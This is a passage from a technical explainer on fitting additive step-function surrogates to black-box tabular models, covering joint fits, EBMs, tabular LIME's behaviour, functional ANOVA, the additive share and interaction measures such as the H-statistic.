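| Splines, joint fit | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The joint fits have the lowest error in every column. Their error is roughly half that of partial dependence on the Loan and Magic data, while on FICO the methods differ little. Trees and splines are almost equally faithful, so using steps instead of smooth curves loses very little faithfulness here, at least when the number of steps is unlimited.

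Bikeshare and Loan are regression tasks with their own units, and the other three columns are in log-odds. An error of 0.15 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.54, and an error of 1.78 moves it to 0.86. How much an error of 1.78 matters also depends on how widely the network's log-odds vary, since a shift from 8 to 6 barely changes the probability. A comparison of AUC suggests that the Magic surrogate does miss something substantial.

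That comparison comes from the latest version of the work, retitled *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023). This version concentrates on how different additive methods treat interactions and correlated features. Its main text reports accuracy on the true labels, so the fidelity figures above come from the earlier version. On Magic, the network had an AUC of 0.941 and the boosted-tree surrogate had 0.908. On Pneumonia and FICO, the surrogates matched their networks to within 0.001.

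In the revised paper, Tan and colleagues report that, on data from a known additive formula, the large network's surrogate was slightly more accurate than the network, with an RMSE of 0.12 against 0.14. This is probably because the network had learned combinations of features that play no part in the formula, and a sum of one-feature functions can't reproduce them. In such a case, the plots make the network look better than it is because they leave out some of its errors.

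### Recovering known bins

Boosted trees produce steps whether or not the black box has them, so a reader needs evidence that the large ones are real. In the earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues tested this on the pneumonia data, knowing where the steps should be. They divided continuous measurements into medical bins, as a doctor might sort temperatures into normal, mild fever and high fever, and trained a network on the bins. They then fitted a surrogate to the network's outputs, using the original continuous measurements as inputs. The surrogate could therefore find the bin boundaries only through the network's behaviour.

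The plots for blood oxygen and respiration rate showed the expected intervals and differed from the plots for a second network trained on the continuous values. This is good evidence that a joint fit can find cut points that are really in the black box. But it covers only two plotted features, and Tan and colleagues judged the match by eye. The test also doesn't measure how often a surrogate would put a convincing step where a network's output changes smoothly.

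Tests of this kind are valuable because two models can make similar predictions but work differently. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of interpreting random forests in 11 simulated settings and on 67 benchmark datasets. In the classification simulations, a single representative tree from the forest came closest to using the same variables as the forest, although other methods ranked higher on predictions. The surrogates fitted to the forests' predictions were trees and linear regressions, so the study does not show how additive step functions would have ranked.

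### What labels leave out

A label shows only which side of a threshold the score falls on. Suppose that a feature has six equally common values and that the black box gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.97. The first three values are labeled no and the last three yes. One stump between the third and fourth values reproduces all six labels, so AdaBoost would have no errors left to correct. But the log-odds rise steadily from −3.9 to 3.5, and a surrogate with only that cut point explains at most 70% of their variance, despite its 100% fidelity to the labels.

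Fitting a surrogate to a black box's labels harms the step heights more than the cut points. Multiplying all of the black box's log-odds by ten leaves its labels unchanged, so the surrogate can't distinguish a cautious classifier from an overconfident one. When Tan and colleagues followed a network's shape functions during training on a medical dataset, they mainly saw the log-odds grow in size beyond the level that was best for new cases, rather than the bumpier curves they had expected from overfitting. A surrogate fitted to the labels could easily have failed to show this growth.

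Agreement on labels also looks high whenever one class is common. If a black box approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate with no steps that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. In the breast cancer data, about 65% of the training cases are benign, so the fidelity of the surrogate with three stumps should be compared with a baseline of roughly 65%.

Labels are still the right choice if the black box returns nothing else. They also avoid the clipping problem for classifiers that output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A reader who only wants to know where decisions change may not need scores, but a reader who sees a plot of step heights may also want to know how much each feature matters, and labels aren't enough to determine that.

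### One optimisation for cut points and levels

Boosting finds its cut points greedily. It picks the stump or tree that helps most at the moment and never goes back to remove it. The fused-lasso additive model, which Petersen, Witten and Simon (2016) introduced in *Fused Lasso Additive Model*, chooses all the cut points and levels in a single optimisation. It was designed for observed outcomes, but an analyst can put the black box's scores fᵢ in their place. Sort the observed values of feature j as v₁ < v₂ < …, and minimise

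½ Σᵢ [fᵢ − b − Σⱼ hⱼ(xᵢⱼ)]² + λ Σⱼ Σ_k |hⱼ(v_k+1) − hⱼ(v_k)|

The first part is the squared error of the joint fit. The second part penalises the absolute difference in level between neighbouring values of a feature, which makes many of these differences exactly zero. The function is flat where a difference is zero. Each remaining difference marks a cut point, and its size is the height of the jump there. A large enough λ flattens a feature's function completely, which removes the feature from the surrogate. Because the problem is convex, a solver that converges reaches the lowest possible loss wherever it starts.

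This penalty behaves differently from the one in maidrr, which charges for the number of groups. Take again the six values 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.55, with one case for each and no other features. With λ = 0.03, the solution is

0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.30, 0.32, 0.52

The first three values merge, as they should. But 0.30 and 0.32 remain separate, although maidrr would merge them for most reasonable settings. On a rising curve the penalty depends only on the total rise, so dividing the rise into more steps does not increase it. The penalty also pulls the ends towards each other, raising the lowest level from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowering the highest from 0.55 to 0.52. Increasing λ would pull the ends closer together long before it merged 0.30 with 0.32.

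To get a few readable steps, it helps to merge nearly equal levels in the fused-lasso solution and then refit the remaining levels without the penalty. Refitting undoes the shrinkage, which would otherwise make the black box seem less responsive to a feature than it is.

### Explainable boosting machines

By contrast, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) is not designed to keep the number of steps small. The training algorithm first divides each continuous feature into fine bins, then boosts small trees on one feature at a time, as in the surrogates of Tan and colleagues. It cycles through the features many times, making a small change at each visit. After training, all the trees on a feature are combined into a single table with one value per bin, so a prediction only requires looking up one value per feature and adding them. The model can also include terms for selected pairs of features.

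People usually train EBMs on true labels. But in the revised version of their paper, Tan and colleagues build their tree surrogates with InterpretML, the software package that provides EBMs, so these surrogates are in effect EBMs trained on a network's outputs.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 256 bins per feature. With that many levels, the error from replacing a smooth curve with steps is negligible. For a straight line, it would be 1/256² of the variance, or less than 0.002%. But 256 levels are too many to read one by one. The plot looks like a slightly ragged curve, and the reader has to judge which jumps deserve attention.

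### Forests without their training data

Every joint fit described so far needs rows of data on which to compare the surrogate with the black box. In *GAM Forest Explanation*, Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues (2023) consider an outsider, such as a certification authority, who has a complete forest of decision trees but isn't allowed to see its training data. Their method, GEF, generates rows from the thresholds in the trees.

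GEF starts by selecting the features that reduced the forest's training error most. For each one, it collects the forest's thresholds for it and derives a list of values to sample. The simplest rule takes the midpoints between neighbouring thresholds and adds one value beyond each end, at a distance of a twentieth of the thresholds' range. If a forest splits the debt ratio at 20%, 30% and 40%, the list is 19%, 25%, 35% and 41%. Four other rules shorten the list when there are many thresholds, for example by taking quantiles or clusters of them. GEF then draws a random value for each feature from its list, gets the forest's prediction for the resulting row, and repeats this to build a synthetic dataset. It then fits an additive model to the forest's predictions, with a cubic spline for each feature and, optionally, a few terms for pairs of features.

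A forest's output can change only at the thresholds in its trees, so these are a sensible guide to where it does change. Its partial dependence on a feature is therefore a step function, but the splines smooth over the steps. Stumps would suit a forest better than splines for someone who wants to know where its output jumps.

The sampling has a bigger consequence because Lucchese and colleagues draw each feature's value independently, even if the features were closely related in the real data. The fit then gives as much weight to combinations that never occur as to common ones. For the ten applicants, this sampling would make the four combinations of income and debt equally likely. The best additive fit would then give each advantage 2.0, compared with 1.75 in the joint fit to the real applicants and 1.2 in the partial dependence curves. Its R² would be 0.67 on the synthetic rows but 0.61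 on the ten real applicants, lower than for the joint fit or the partial dependence curves. An outsider without the real data cannot measure that drop.

### Tabular foundation models

The newest black-box models for tabular data are foundation models such as TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many synthetic datasets. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and makes predictions without further training. Two papers from 2026 distil such models, which means transferring some of what a model has learned to a simpler one. Neither directly extends the experiments of Tan and colleagues.

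Jia and colleagues use TabPFN only to find out which features act together. Their method, TabDistill, hides different subsets of features from TabPFN, works out which combinations affect its predictions, and adds the most frequent ones to an EBM as extra terms. The EBM then learns all its shape functions from the true labels, so its plots describe the data and don't explain TabPFN. They tested the method on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. On the classification tasks, its average rank among nine ways of choosing the terms was 3.05, compared with 3.81 for the standard EBM procedure, so TabPFN's interactions seem to help an additive model predict.

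*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distils tabular foundation models into gradient-boosted trees that run on ordinary processors. The copy takes less computation to run, but each tree normally splits on several features, so the copy cannot be drawn as one plot per feature. The method of Tan and colleagues would apply to TabPFN unchanged, because it needs only the model's log-odds on a set of rows. Those rows should be separate from the labelled rows that TabPFN takes as input, because it may score rows differently when it has already received their labels.

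## Step functions fitted around a single case

A joint fit produces one set of plots for all applicants. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead explains one applicant at a time, usually with a bar chart. In the default version for tabular data, the numbers in that chart define a very coarse additive step-function surrogate, in which each feature's function has only two levels.

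### How default LIME works

The documentation of LIME lists the default settings, and the code in *lime tabular* shows how they fit together. To explain one case, LIME goes through five stages:

1. It divides every continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set.
2. It creates 5,000 samples, the first of which is the case itself. For each of the others, it draws a bin for every feature, independently of the other features, and then a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution.
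3. It sets a variable zⱼ to 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the case on feature j, and to 0 if it doesn't.
4. It queries the black box on every sample and gives the sample a weight of exp(−m / 2ν²). Here m is the number of features on which the sample and the case are in different bins, and ν is a setting called the bandwidth.
5. It fits a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares, with a small ridge penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero:

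g = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

The bars in the chart show the coefficients. The model is linear in the 0/1 variables, so feature j contributes βⱼ inside the case's bin and 0 outside it. This step function has one cut point if the case is in the lowest or highest quartile and two otherwise. The other three bins all get the same value, even if the black box's predictions differ between them.

The weights are also less local than the method's name suggests. The default bandwidth is 0.75√d for d features, so a sample that differs from the case on every feature still has exp(−0.89), or 41%, of the case's own weight, regardless of the number of features.

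### A constant slope with changing signs

Suppose a black box has a single feature x, uniform between 0 and 1, and its score is f(x) = x. If all samples have equal weight, the coefficient is the average score inside the case's bin minus the average score outside it. For a case in the third quartile, the inside average is 0.625 and the outside average is (0.125 + 0.375 + 0.875) / 3 = 0.458, so the coefficient is +0.167. The last column of the table shows the share of the score's variance that the two-level step reproduces.

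| Case's quartile | Average inside | Average outside | Coefficient | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.500 | 56% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.542 | −0.167 | 6% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.458 | +0.167 | 6% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | +0.500 | 56% |

A case at 0.49 gets a negative bar and a case at 0.51 a positive one, although the slope is 1 at both. The coefficient compares the case's bin with the rest of the range, so a negative bar does not mean that a higher x would lower the score. The figures in the last column are low almost entirely because three bins are merged into one. A step function with a separate level in each of the four quartile bins would reproduce 94% of the variance.

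With five bins, a case in the middle bin, from 0.4 to 0.6, gets a coefficient of zero however steep the line is, because the average is 0.5 both inside and outside the bin.

### What Garreau and von Luxburg prove

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the coefficients for any number of features. They assumed that the score is bounded and left out feature selection and the ridge penalty, which makes almost no difference with 5,000 samples and a reasonable bandwidth. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle at fixed values. If all weights are equal and there are p bins, these values are

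βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (average score with feature j in the case's bin − average score overall)

For the case in the third quartile, this is 4/3 × (0.625 − 0.5) = 0.167, as before. The proof guarantees convergence only for very large samples, for example more than 10¹⁶ with ten features and four bins. But the formulas closely matched repeated runs with 5,000 samples for linear models with 10 and 20 features.

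Garreau and von Luxburg's result for additive functions is the most encouraging one for step-function surrogates. If the black box's score is a sum of one-feature functions, the coefficient for feature j depends only on feature j's function. It equals that function's average in the case's bin minus its average over the other bins, so LIME doesn't mix up the contributions of different features. For a linear score, the coefficient is the feature's slope times a number that depends only on the bins. That number can be negative or zero, as in the example. In their linear model of ten features, each uniform between −10 and 10, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients for the same case close to zero.

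They also prove that a feature the black box never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, even if the black box isn't additive. To check this, they trained a model on wine data without the last six features, and LIME gave all six features coefficients near zero.

This guarantee doesn't extend to features that matter only somewhere else. Suppose a tree gives a score of 1 inside a small rectangle of incomes and debt ratios and 0 everywhere else. For an applicant in the same two bins as the rectangle, LIME gives income a positive coefficient. If the applicant moves to any other debt bin, no change in income alone can raise the score, yet at the default bandwidth the income coefficient is still 64% of what it was. It doesn't matter how far away the new bin is, because the weights depend only on the number of mismatched bins. Garreau and von Luxburg found such artifacts in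 a tree fitted to a single bump and expect them to be less visible with many features, since a case then rarely lines up with the bump. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME has trouble detecting which features matter locally when the black box uses different formulas in different regions.

The bandwidth cancels out of the formula when the black box is additive, but otherwise it can even change a coefficient's sign, as happened to one feature of a kernel model that Garreau and von Luxburg trained on the wine data. An analyst can therefore roughly test for interactions by rerunning LIME at several bandwidths. If a coefficient changes by more than the sampling noise, the black box has interactions.

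The test fails at very small bandwidths. Garreau and von Luxburg state that all coefficients then go to zero, which for additive scores seems to contradict their formula. The ridge penalty probably explains this, because the formula omits it and it dominates once almost every sample has a negligible weight. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the surrogate can degenerate as the bandwidth approaches zero. Weighting samples by their actual distance from the case has a different problem. An earlier analysis of that weighting, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), showed that a badly chosen bandwidth could erase an important feature even from the explanation of a linear model.

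Finally, LIME uses only the case's bins, not its exact values. Two applicants who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, up to sampling noise. If the black box scores them quite differently, the surrogate cannot match both scores. But nearly identical applicants on either side of a quartile can get very different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these jumps may explain some of the instability other researchers have observed in LIME.

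### Piecewise-linear surrogates

*Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (2026) introduces PL-LIME, which replaces the single linear fit with a piecewise-linear function for each feature, anchored at the case. The simplest such function has one slope below the case's value and another above it. For f(x) = x, both slopes are 1 wherever the case lies, so the sign no longer changes at the median.

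Two slopes can also describe a bend. Suppose the lender's score is flat up to a debt ratio of 40% and falls after that. An applicant at exactly 40% would get a slope of zero on the left and a negative slope on the right. Paying off debt would not raise this applicant's score, but taking on more would lower it. A single straight line would give a moderate slope in both directions, and LIME's default bar would only compare the applicant's quartile with the other three.

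PL-LIME first estimates the local functions, then multiplies each by a nonnegative factor. A factor of zero removes the feature, while a positive factor scales its effect without changing the direction. Both stages use the same objective. LIME, by contrast, selects features in a separate step. With its default limit of ten features, it fits a model to all the features, keeps the ten with the largest coefficients, and fits again. It can also select features with the lasso, a regression that sets some coefficients to zero, but *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee which features the explanation will include. If two features have similar coefficients, a new set of random samples may change which one is selected.

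In experiments on synthetic and real datasets, PL-LIME had higher local fidelity and stability than LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives general definitions of both terms. Local fidelity is fidelity on the samples generated around the case, and stability is how similar the explanations of the same case are across repeated random sampling.

One would expect a more flexible function to have higher fidelity. The gain in stability is more interesting, because extra flexibility often makes estimates noisier. But stability is not evidence that an explanation is right. With enough samples, default LIME gives the case at 0.49 a misleading coefficient of about −0.167 every time. The argument for PL-LIME is also aimed at LIME's assumption that each feature has a constant local slope. LIME without bins makes that assumption, and researchers also used this version in a fidelity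 comparison with other methods. The default version has a different fault, which is that it has no slopes.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) used a related method, fitting piecewise-linear local surrogates, and reduced the RMSE by an average of 32% relative to other local methods on five datasets. This gives some idea of the possible gain, but they also changed the sampling, so the piecewise-linear functions may account for only part of the reduction.

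### From single cases to the whole classifier

If the black box is additive, an analyst can combine LIME explanations of many cases into a picture of the whole classifier. In the example, the coefficients for the four quartiles were −0.5, −0.167, +0.167 and +0.5. Multiplying them by (p − 1)/p, or 3/4, gives −0.375, −0.125, +0.125 and +0.375. These are exactly the four bin averages of f(x) = x minus the overall average of 0.5, so the four bars together form a correct step function, although each is misleading by itself.

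Four LIME explanations are enough to plot the step functions for any number of features. The analyst makes up one row that lies in the lowest quartile of every feature, another in the second quartile of every feature, and so on, and runs LIME on each. The resulting plots have the right levels if the black box is additive, but their cut points are still the quartiles of the training data, so they don't show where the score changes.

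In classification mode, LIME works with probabilities, so interactions would appear even in a model like the lender's surrogate, which is additive only in log-odds. Analysts can avoid this by running LIME in regression mode on the log-odds.

When features interact, a collection of explanations can reveal information that a single global plot does not show, though default LIME shows it only faintly. Suppose the score is +1 if two features are on the same side of their medians and −1 otherwise. The partial dependence on each feature is flat. Take a case in the top quartile of both. With the second feature held fixed, the average score is 1 when the first feature is in its top quartile and −1/3 when it is elsewhere, a difference of 1.33. At the default bandwidth, LIME gives the first feature a coefficient of only 0.16. If the second feature is in its bottom quartile instead, the coefficient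 is −0.16. An analyst who compares the two cases learns that the effect of the first feature depends on the second, but would underestimate the size of that effect by a factor of eight. Averaging the coefficients over all cases gives zero, as does weighting all samples equally.

The separate explanations also don't combine into one surrogate. Each has its own intercept and weights, and when two of them differ on a feature, LIME has no rule for choosing which one applies to a third case. R-LOCO, a method in *Regional Explanations*, is a compromise between local and global explanation. It divides the input space into regions where the same features matter to a similar degree, applies a global attribution method inside each region, and explains a case by the region it belongs to.

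## What a sum of one-feature functions leaves out

Better cut points and a joint fit bring a surrogate closer to the black box, but if the features interact, even the best sum of one-feature functions misses part of the black box's score. We can calculate the exact size of that part if the features are statistically independent, so assume for now that they are.

### Main effects and interactions

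Functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance in statistics, writes a score as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair of features, and so on up to a function of all d features:

f(x) = f̄ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ_j<k f_jk(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

The same score can be written as many different sums of functions of one or more features. One method picks a single sum by requiring each function to average zero over any one of its features, whatever values its other features have. The functions of one feature are called main effects, and the rest are interactions. Wassily Hoeffding published this decomposition in 1948, and Giles Hooker used it in 2004 to look for additive structure in black-box functions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes it as probably the most popular way to separate main effects from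 interactions, which LIME and Shapley values do not do.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if two features are both positive and 0 otherwise, and each feature is independently positive half the time. The average output is 0.25, and the terms are as follows.

| Case | Constant | First feature | Second feature | Pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither positive | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
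| Only the first positive | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Only the second positive | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both positive | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

An additive surrogate has no terms for interactions between pairs of features. With ten features, the full decomposition has 1,024 terms, and the surrogate keeps only 11, the constant and one function for each feature.

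### Why partial dependence gives the best additive fit

If the features are independent, subtracting the mean score f̄ from each partial dependence curve gives that feature's main effect. We write cⱼ(v) = PDⱼ(v) − f̄ for the centred curve of feature j, f_add for f̄ plus the sum of these curves, and r = f − f_add for the remainder. Selbæk and Hammer prove that no additive function has a lower mean squared error than f_add. A short version of the proof has three steps, where E is the average over all cases.

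1. Because the features are independent, the other features have the same distribution whatever value feature j takes. Overwriting feature j with v therefore gives the same average score as looking only at the cases where xⱼ is v. The average of f over those cases is f̄ + cⱼ(v).
2. Over the same cases, the curves of all the other features still average zero. So f_add also averages f̄ + cⱼ(v), and r averages zero at every value of every feature.
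3. Let g be any other additive function. The difference D = f_add − g is again a constant plus a sum of one-feature functions. Each of these functions is constant wherever its feature is fixed, and r averages zero there, so E[r·D] = 0. It follows that

E[(f − g)²] = E[(r + D)²] = E[r²] + E[D²] ≥ E[r²]

Equality requires D to be zero, so f_add is the only minimizer. Giving each curve its own fitted multiplier cannot improve the result, since the new sum would still be an additive function.

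The last formula also applies when an analyst approximates the curves with steps. D is then the part of the curves that the steps miss, and because the features are independent, E[D²] is the sum of the losses on the separate features. The error of a step-function surrogate is therefore exactly the error from interactions plus the error from coarse steps.

### The additive share

The additive share is the fraction of the variance of the black box's scores that f_add reproduces:

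additive share = 1 − E[(f − f_add)²] / Var(f)

No additive surrogate can have a higher R² than the share of the output's variance that the best sum of one-feature functions explains. For the classifier that requires both features to be positive, the remainder is the pair column, which is always +0.25 or −0.25. Its mean square is 1/16 and the output's variance is 3/16, so the share is 1 − (1/16)/(3/16) = 2/3.

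Under a different rule, the classifier outputs 1 if exactly one feature is positive. If we set the first feature to a positive value in every case, the output is 1 for the half of the cases whose second feature is not positive, so the average is 0.5. If we set it to a negative value, the output is 1 for the other half, and the average is again 0.5. Both curves are flat, and f_add is 0.5 everywhere. Its mean squared error of 1/4 equals the variance, so the share of variance it explains is 0. Someone looking at the two plots would conclude that the classifier ignores both features, although nothing else affects its output. maidrr would drop both features before looking for pairs.

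Perfect cancellation of this kind is rare, but something close to it occurs in real data. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) decomposed a model of bicycle rentals and found that the feature marking working days had two-way interactions but no main effect. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, shows why the feature still matters. In Washington, D.C., rentals dropped sharply at 8 in the morning and stayed low until 5 in the afternoon on working days, but not on other days. A single plot for the hour of the day averages these two patterns, so it doesn't accurately describe either type of day.

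For the rule that requires both features, f_add takes the values −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so a threshold at 0.5 reproduces every label even though f_add leaves a third of the variance unexplained. No additive surrogate can reproduce every label for the rule that requires exactly one feature. In any additive function, the score with both features positive plus the score with neither positive equals the sum of the two scores with one positive, so the first two scores can't both lie below a threshold while the other two lie above it.

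The additive share depends on both the black box and the population. If each feature were positive 90% of the time, the share would be 0.95 for the first rule and 0.78 for the second. At 10%, it would be 0.18 and 0.78. A lender who measured the share on last year's applicants would need to measure it again if the mix of applicants changed.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a black box has log-odds of 4a + 4b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. On this scale, raising a always adds 4, and the additive share is 1. On the probability scale, raising a when b = 0 takes the score from 0.500 to 0.982, an increase of 0.482. When b = 1, the score is already 0.982, and raising a adds only 0.018 because a probability cannot go above 1. This interaction lowers the additive share to 0.70 if the four combinations are equally common.

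A classifier can also be additive in probabilities but not in log-odds. If its probability is 0.5 + 0.24a + 0.24b, raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1.05 to the log-odds when b = 0 and 2.85 when b = 1. An additive share is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale is stated, and an analyst whose classifier returns probabilities should calculate it on both scales before concluding that the plots are at fault. Selbæk and Hammer explained probabilities, and saturation near 0 and 1 may account for some of the variance that their curves missed on classification tasks.

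Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the output. If the rule is that exactly one of two features must be positive, making the first feature positive raises the output when the second is negative and lowers it when the second is positive. An increasing transformation can't change either direction. Such reversals are also the most dangerous interactions for a reader of one-feature plots, who will get the direction wrong for some cases. Rescaling also doesn't help when a rule has only two possible outputs, because it still leaves two values, so the share for the rule that requires both features to be positive stays at 2/3.

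### Finding the interactions

The additive share says how much is missing but not which features are responsible. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced the H-statistic, which maidrr uses to rank pairs, to find them. Let PD_jk be the partial dependence on features j and k together. If the two features do not interact, PD_jk is the sum of their separate curves. With all the functions centred, the statistic is

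H²_jk = Σᵢ [PD_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PD_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

The separate curves miss 1/3 of the variance of the joint function when the rule requires both features, and all of it when the rule requires exactly one. With only two features, the missed fraction is 1 minus the additive share.

A second version tests whether feature j interacts with anything at all. It uses PD₋ⱼ, the partial dependence on all the features except j:

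H²ⱼ = Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PD₋ⱼ(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

Friedman and Popescu recommend computing Hⱼ for every feature, then H_jk for the features that stand out, and then a similar statistic for triples. They tried this on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, of which only eight mattered. The procedure correctly found a three-way interaction among the first three features and a separate interaction between the fourth and fifth. It found no interactions involving the next three, whose effects were additive. Allowing interactions reduced the model's average error in estimating the true function, relative to a constant guess, from 0.43 to 0.18.

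To decide how large a value of H, which measures interaction strength, counts as evidence of an interaction, one can generate artificial outcomes from an additive model, retrain the full model on them, and see what values of H arise by chance. This tests whether the interaction exists in the data. An explanation of a black box should also include interactions that the model learned by accident, because they still affect its scores. For that purpose, the only noise that matters is in the averages used to compute H, and averaging over more cases reduces it.

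The H-statistic is unreliable when two features hardly affect the score, because both sums are then close to zero and their ratio can be almost anything. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports that, for boosted trees on simulated data, the H-statistic failed to detect the one true interaction and was highest for two pairs of features that had no effect in the simulation. Friedman and Popescu had suggested dividing by the variance of the whole score instead, which gives trivial interactions low values. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) advises checking any high value against a plot of the two features together, since nobody has established critical values. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), there are also no agreed thresholds for a weak or strong interaction, and H can exceed 1. The exact value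 can't exceed 1 when the features are independent, because the squared sizes of the main effects and the interaction then add up to that of the joint function. Correlated features or estimates from small samples can push H above 1.

Molnar and colleagues measure the interactions in a whole model with a single number, interaction strength (IAS). It is the squared error of the sum of accumulated local effects curves, divided by the variance of the scores. Selbæk and Hammer note that these curves coincide with the partial dependence curves when the features are independent. In that case, IAS is 1 minus the additive share. IAS is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't identify which features interact. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a search over several types of model that minimised IAS together with prediction error, the number of features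 and the complexity of the main effects. Someone who has not yet chosen a black box can use such a search to find an accurate one that one-feature plots describe well.

Checking features in pairs can also miss an interaction that depends on a third feature. One of Friedman's simulated functions contains the term 15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2), where all three features average zero. x₄ and x₅ therefore interact with strength 15(x₆ + 0.2), which is 33 when x₆ is 2 and −27 when x₆ is −2, but only 3 on average. An analyst who checked only that pair would think the two features were nearly additive.

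### Tables for pairs of features

The most direct remedy is to add the missing pair terms. If both features are divided into intervals, the pair term is a table with one number for each combination of intervals. For the rule that exactly one of the two features must be positive, a two-by-two table raises R² from 0 to 1.

A smooth interaction needs a larger table. Take the function

f(x) = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃

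with each feature uniform between −1 and 1. The three terms have variances of 1/3, 16/3 and 1. The product x₂x₃ has no main effects, because for any fixed x₂ it averages x₂ times zero, so the additive share is 5.67/6.67 = 0.85. If we keep the one-feature curves exact and add a 2-by-2 table for x₂ and x₃, R² rises to 0.93. A 4-by-4 table brings it to 0.98.

Ten features with five intervals each have 50 levels. A table for every pair would add 1,125 cells, so in practice an analyst can include only a few pairs. Each cell is also hard to interpret until the reader adds it to the two main effects. In the first table above, the pair term is +0.25 both when the output is 0 and when it is 1.

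*How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2023) applies functional ANOVA to a classifier's log-odds, keeps the terms for single features and pairs of features, and uses a lasso to select among them. The resulting models predict well with few terms. On German credit data, a neural network with 24 inputs had an AUC of 0.815, and a model with 12 of its terms had 0.818. The paper reports the models' accuracy but not their fidelity to the black box, and some of its results suggest that fidelity was low. On diabetes data, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.816, while the two models built from their terms had 0.847 and 0.881. A model that ranked the cases as the trees did would have had the same AUC as the trees, so these two must have ranked them differently.

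### Function trees

Friedman's function trees can represent interactions of any order without a table for every combination. Each node has a function of one feature. A node's term is the product of the functions along the path from the root to that node, and the prediction is the sum of the terms. A node directly below the root contributes a main effect. A node directly below that one, if it uses a different feature, contributes a product of two functions, which can express an interaction.

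The algorithm starts with a constant and repeatedly adds the node that reduces the squared error most. After each addition, it refits the functions of all existing nodes, and it stops when the error on separate test data no longer falls. On a simulated function of eight features, with two pair interactions and the three-way term described above, a tree with nine functions explained 97% of the variance. On data from a simulated robot arm, the tree needed only two of the 32 inputs to explain 97%.

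Friedman fitted these trees to outcomes, so the percentages do not measure fidelity to a black box. But the algorithm needs only inputs and function values, so an analyst could fit a tree to a black box's scores instead. The trees' accuracy suggests that they are flexible enough for this. On the bicycle data, the function tree had a relative error of 0.34, compared with 0.37 for XGBoost and 0.38 for a random forest. Its error was also significantly lower with pair and three-way interactions than with main effects alone.

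Function trees also make it much faster to find interactions. Friedman estimates that an exhaustive search using ordinary partial dependence would take about 36 days on a laptop for 30 features and interactions of up to four features. Building the tree took 14.5 seconds and ruled out most of the candidates, and computing the remaining partial dependence functions took half a second.

Trees of functions are harder to read than step plots, because the contribution of a lower node depends on the value of every function above it. Friedman therefore extracts the main effects and interactions from the tree and plots those, instead of asking readers to interpret each node. This works well for interactions between two features and tolerably for three. In a tree fitted to the running times of a matrix program, there was a strong interaction among four settings. Displaying it took nine heat maps, and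 Friedman says that no two-dimensional display can represent it completely.

### Separate surrogates for separate regions

Another approach uses a decision tree to divide the feature space into regions and fits a separate additive surrogate in each, so each region has its own plots. For the rule that exactly one of two features must be positive, one split on the first feature is enough. Within each half, the output depends only on the second feature, rising with it in one half and falling in the other.

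Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, tested four algorithms that build such trees, with a linear model in each region. Linear models are additive, as sums of step functions are, so the results also apply to step functions, apart from the loss that comes from coarse steps. For the black box, they trained an XGBoost model on each test function, one of which was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, the example used above for pair tables. The table gives the average results on this function for the SLIM algorithm at three settings. The first row is the additive share of the true function, and the last column is the number of regions times the number of features, which is three.

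| Regions | R² on unseen data | Plots to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 3 |
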